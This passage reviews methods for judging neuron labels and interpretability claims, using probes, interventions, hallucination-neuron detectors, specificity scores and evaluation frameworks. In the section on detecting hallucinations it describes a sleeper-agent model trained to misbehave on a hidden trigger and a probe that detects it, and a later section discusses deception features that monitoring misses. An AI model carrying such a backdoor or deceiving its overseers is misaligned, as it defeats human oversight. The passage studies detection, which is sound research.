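Barez and colleagues consider probes suitable for showing that information is present, for screening, and for suggesting hypotheses that researchers then test with interventions. They reject probes as evidence that the network uses the information or that the network is safe. A label based on a neuron's activations is the same kind of evidence, so the same limits seem right for it.

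A description of a mechanism needs more than evidence of what information a system encodes. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, warn against assuming that the system uses that information.

The other shortcut is to treat evidence that a component matters as evidence of what it does. Suddenly silencing a particular brain region in zebra finches immediately impairs their singing, yet the birds recover their song after researchers permanently destroy that region. Hu and colleagues explain that sudden silencing also disturbs the circuits that receive the region's signals. Artificial networks also have the opposite problem. When researchers switch off an attention head, later components can partly make up for the loss, so the head may look less important than it is.

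*Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) applies a similar standard to attention heads. Establishing that a head has a role such as "tracks the subject of the sentence" requires interventions designed to test that role. It is not enough to show that the head matters to the model's behaviour, that it carries readable information, and that undoing its removal restores the behaviour.

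Hu and colleagues recommend stating the operation that a component supposedly performs, then predicting what an intervention should change and what it should leave the same. For neuron 10,436 in Llama, one hypothesis is that strong negative activations promote numbers ending in 7. Testing this with an intervention would be more informative than collecting another list of top examples. If the hypothesis is right, making the activation more negative should make 7 more likely as the last digit of both sums and years, without making 6 or 8 more likely. If all years became more likely, the published label would be closer to the truth.

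A description of a neuron can be good enough even if it leaves out much of what the neuron does. To explain how Llama adds two numbers, researchers need to know what the neuron does during addition, but not what it does when Llama processes recipes. They should then limit their claim to addition.

### Detecting hallucinations

A detector can work even when no one knows how the model produces the behaviour being detected. Barez and colleagues describe one that MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) built for a "sleeper agent", a language model deliberately trained to misbehave when a hidden trigger appeared in the prompt. The researchers compared the model's activations on simple pairs of answers, such as "yes" and "no" to a question about whether it was doing something dangerous. They used the difference as a direction, and activation along it distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary ones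 with an AUROC above 0.99. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, show how a good detector can encourage claims that go beyond the evidence. They re-examined an earlier report that a tiny share of a language model's neurons detect and help cause hallucinations (answers the facts don't support). They asked Google's Gemma 3 4B each question ten times and kept only those it always got right or always got wrong. They then trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart, with a penalty for using many neurons.

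The classifier selected nine of 348,160 neurons for trivia questions (AUROC 0.81), eight for biomedical questions (0.97) and four for questions from web searches (0.63). These small sets of neurons carry information about wrong answers, but how useful they are depends on the subject. A detector in everyday use would also have to handle questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, which were left out of the training data.

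The evidence that these are *the* hallucination neurons is much weaker. In the runs that Cavus and colleagues checked for correlated neurons, 19 of the 22 chosen neurons had a correlation above 0.7, positive or negative, with at least one neuron the classifier had not chosen. When they resampled the training data, the average overlap (intersection over union) between the chosen sets was between 0.45 and 0.69. A classifier with a different penalty, which spreads weight over similar neurons, gave its highest weights to mostly different neurons.

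If two neurons carry nearly the same signal, a detector can use either one. But this redundancy matters to someone who wants to remove hallucinations by editing neurons, because the signal would remain in the neurons that the classifier did not select.

### Edits that do something else

Cavus and colleagues also set the nine trivia neurons to zero, and the share of correct answers fell from 49.6% to 47.2%. This drop was statistically significant, so the neurons probably affect the answers. When they doubled the neurons' activations instead, the share was 49.0%. But if these neurons caused hallucinations, as the name "hallucination neurons" implies, setting them to zero should have made the model more accurate.

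The way Cavus and colleagues chose the neurons may explain part of this. They kept every neuron to which the classifier gave any weight, which could include neurons that signal a correct answer. The effect may also be less specific to the chosen neurons than it seems. The paper lists a random baseline of 48.2%, and if this is the accuracy after suppressing random neurons from the same layers, more than half of the drop would have occurred with random neurons too.

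Five checks have been proposed as a minimum for claims that particular neurons are responsible for a behaviour. Researchers should look for other neurons with nearly the same activations, repeat the selection on resampled data, and see whether another kind of classifier chooses the same neurons. They should also compare the effects of intervening on the chosen neurons and on random ones, and repeat the search on other datasets and models. These checks can reveal that the choice of neurons was arbitrary, but they don't measure what else changes when those neurons are edited.

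Barez and colleagues offer a measure of that, which they call specificity:

specificity = effect on the target behaviour / sum of the effects on all tested behaviours

The formula uses the absolute size of each effect, and its sum includes the effect on the target. Suppose an edit reduces false medical claims by 10 percentage points and lowers accuracy by 3 points in arithmetic and 7 in translation. Its specificity is 10 out of 20, or 0.5. Without the translation test, it would have been 10 out of 13, or 0.77. A high score therefore means little unless the researchers chose demanding control tasks. For a polysemantic neuron, those tasks should cover everything else that makes it fire.

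### Agreement between independent tests

One proposed standard is that several kinds of evidence should agree, as they mostly did for the curve detector 3b:379. Agreement is stronger evidence when the tests can fail separately. Suppose a wrong label has a 20% chance of passing each of three tests. If the tests are independent, its chance of passing all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If all three use the same top examples and the error lies outside them, a label that passes the first test may always pass the other two, which would leave the chance at 20%.

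Drawings, weights and photographs are fairly independent sources of evidence about a curve detector, much more independent than three language models that read the same ten excerpts. Hu and colleagues make the related point that every conclusion about a mechanism depends partly on how researchers measured it. In their example, the result of copying activations from one run of a model to another can change with how researchers altered the input and which score they chose.

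### Five dimensions

Barez and colleagues propose a broader framework for evaluating claims about neurons, features and circuits, with five dimensions.

Attribution faithfulness is how closely a component's estimated importance matches the measured effect of intervening on it. Completeness is how much of a behaviour the explanation accounts for, for example the share of prompts on which an intervention has a meaningful effect. Stability means that the finding holds under changes that should not matter, such as a new random initialisation or a paraphrased prompt.

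Causal validity covers specificity, necessity and sufficiency. A component is necessary to the extent that performance drops without it, and sufficient to the extent that performance survives when researchers replace everything else with reference activations. Human interpretability is how much an explanation helps people in practice. Researchers can measure it by asking one group to predict the model's behaviour with the explanation and another without it. If the first group is right 75% of the time and the second 60%, the explanation adds 15 percentage points. This test can reveal when a label convinces people but doesn't help them predict the model's behaviour.

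Barez and colleagues want researchers to report results on all five dimensions, along with failures and comparisons with simple baselines. They argue that a strong method should do well on every dimension. That standard is sensible for a method that claims to reveal mechanisms, but too strict for some uses of a single neuron. Few neurons are sufficient for any behaviour on their own, and a detector can work without causing the behaviour it detects, as the sleeper-agent example in their paper shows. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds for success may be arbitrary, that the full set of tests can take substantial resources, and that results depend on the task.

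### How an average hides a failure

In the master's thesis *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, Bocini (2025) proposes a single score for a neuron, the average of four numbers between 0 and 1. Selectivity measures how well the neuron's activations separate pictures of a concept from other pictures. Causal impact measures how much zeroing or doubling the neuron's activation changes the network's final description of a picture. Robustness measures how steady the activation stays when noise, shuffled image parts or small adversarial changes distort a picture that people can still recognise. Human consistency is the share of strongly activating pictures of the concept, including synthetic ones made to excite the neuron, in which people recognise the concept.

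Bocini tested ten highly selective neurons in CLIP. Five of them show the range of results:

| Neuron | Selectivity | Causal impact | Robustness | Human consistency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Donald Trump | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Sailboat | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Arabic alphabet | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
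| Puppies | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.36 |

The Trump and sailboat neurons have the same average, 0.533, for different reasons. People recognise sailboats more reliably, but the Trump neuron has about twice the causal impact. The Trump neuron is therefore the better choice for someone who wants to edit the network, and the sailboat neuron for someone who wants clear pictures for a lecture, but neither person could tell this from the average.

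An average can also hide a serious weakness. A neuron with three perfect scores and a zero would average 0.75, higher than any of Bocini's ten neurons. If the zero were for causal impact, editing the neuron would do nothing. If it were for robustness, a little noise could disable a detector based on the neuron. For most uses, setting a minimum for each score that matters and ignoring the rest makes more sense. Bocini advises reporting all four scores alongside the average.

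Causal impact measures the size of a change but not its direction, so a high score doesn't show that the neuron pushes the network towards the concept. Bocini says the Arabic neuron has "zero causality", although its score of 0.21 is slightly above the average for the ten neurons.

Bocini reports that the average of the three scores that don't involve people predicts human recognition better than selectivity does. But selectivity was almost identical for all ten neurons, so it could hardly predict anything. The three-score average had a rank correlation of 0.33 with human recognition, which could easily be due to chance with only ten neurons (p = 0.35).

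### Short explanations and accurate ones

A longer explanation can cover more of what a neuron does, but it is harder to remember and use. With linear explanations of image neurons, researchers can choose the length by setting how much each new concept must improve the predictions. For neurons near the end of ResNet-50, explanations with one concept accounted for about 6% of the variation in the neurons' activations, compared with about 14% for explanations with up to ten.

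The additional concepts may not be worth reading for a person browsing thousands of neurons, but they matter more to someone who wants to replace a neuron's activations with predicted ones. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* reports that the ablation score for such replacements rises roughly with the square of the correlation, so doubling the correlation would make the score about four times as high. The paper also criticises a method that divides a neuron's activations into five ranges and explains each separately, because the result has 15 concepts that interact in complicated ways.

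Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, prefer explanations that are as accurate as possible for their length. They warn that "simple" can mean mentioning few things, taking few bits to write down, or being the output of a short computer program, and that explanations can rank differently under each meaning. They also prefer explanations that are hard to vary. An explanation is suspect if its supporters can answer every counterexample by adding an exception. "Days of the week, but only after 'on', and also some websites" may fit a neuron's known cases, but each exception makes it less likely to predict the next case.

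Some researchers see promise in compact proofs, which turn an explanation of a network into a proof that its accuracy on a task is at least a certain value. Running the network on every possible input gives the exact accuracy, but the proof is enormous. A shorter proof usually guarantees a lower accuracy. A faithful explanation improves this trade-off because it shows which calculations the proof can safely simplify. Nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees this way for much larger models with superposition. The proofs also concern a whole network's performance, so a good label for one neuron would be only a small part of a proof.

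An explanation can also stay short and accurate if it is limited to one kind of input. For example, "contributes when the sum ends in 7" describes neuron 10,436 well within two-number addition problems, but poorly without that restriction.

### Whether partial explanations do harm

Supporters of partial explanations can point out that people often use incomplete knowledge safely, as doctors did when they knew only that the heart pumps blood. Barez and colleagues relay a similar argument about AI, that complete understanding may be impractical and that partial understanding with strong safeguards may be enough for ordinary services. On this view, waiting for more would delay useful applications and the feedback researchers get from real use.

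But Barez and colleagues also call false confidence perhaps the most insidious risk of interpretability research. In one of their hypothetical cases, a safety team examines the 1,000 autoencoder features that seem most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds none that causes deception, and concludes that the model has become safer. Features the team never examined, because their descriptions seemed harmless, could still contribute to deception. Neuron labels carry the same risk, especially when they are based on text in which the dangerous behaviour rarely occurs.

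Careful work can also produce false confidence. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) explained how small networks learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group, a set with a rule for combining any two members. Stander and colleagues (2024) studied the same task and proposed a different mechanism. A third team found both accounts incomplete and offered a broader one that included them. These networks were small and their task was precisely defined, so explanations of neurons in large language models deserve at least as much caution.

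Both sides are right about different claims. A partial explanation can show that a neuron does one thing, but not that it does only that. It is even less able to show that no neuron in the network does something dangerous. Safety claims are often negative like this, and their strength depends on how much of the network the researchers examined and whether their tests would have found the problem. For example, finding no deception neurons is weak evidence that none exist if the researchers only read labels.

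Tools based on partial explanations can also stop working without anyone noticing. If a detector's users start writing in another language, it may raise fewer alarms, which could look like an improvement. Barez and colleagues recommend monitoring such tools on live data and combining them with safeguards that depend only on the model's behaviour, so that one can catch what the other misses.

### What an honest label should report

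A label that tells its readers what they can use it for would give:

- the exact network and neuron, and the direction of activation if the neuron is gated
- whether the claim is about what makes the neuron fire, what its firing does, or both
- the datasets, the threshold for firing, and the range of activations that the label covers
- precision and recall on a random sample, with a statement of how common the concept was
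- the most important known exceptions, and any other labels that the same method produced on resampled data, as Yan and colleagues suggest
- the results of interventions, including those on random neurons and unrelated tasks, or a plain statement that nobody has tried any
- the uses for which someone has tested the label
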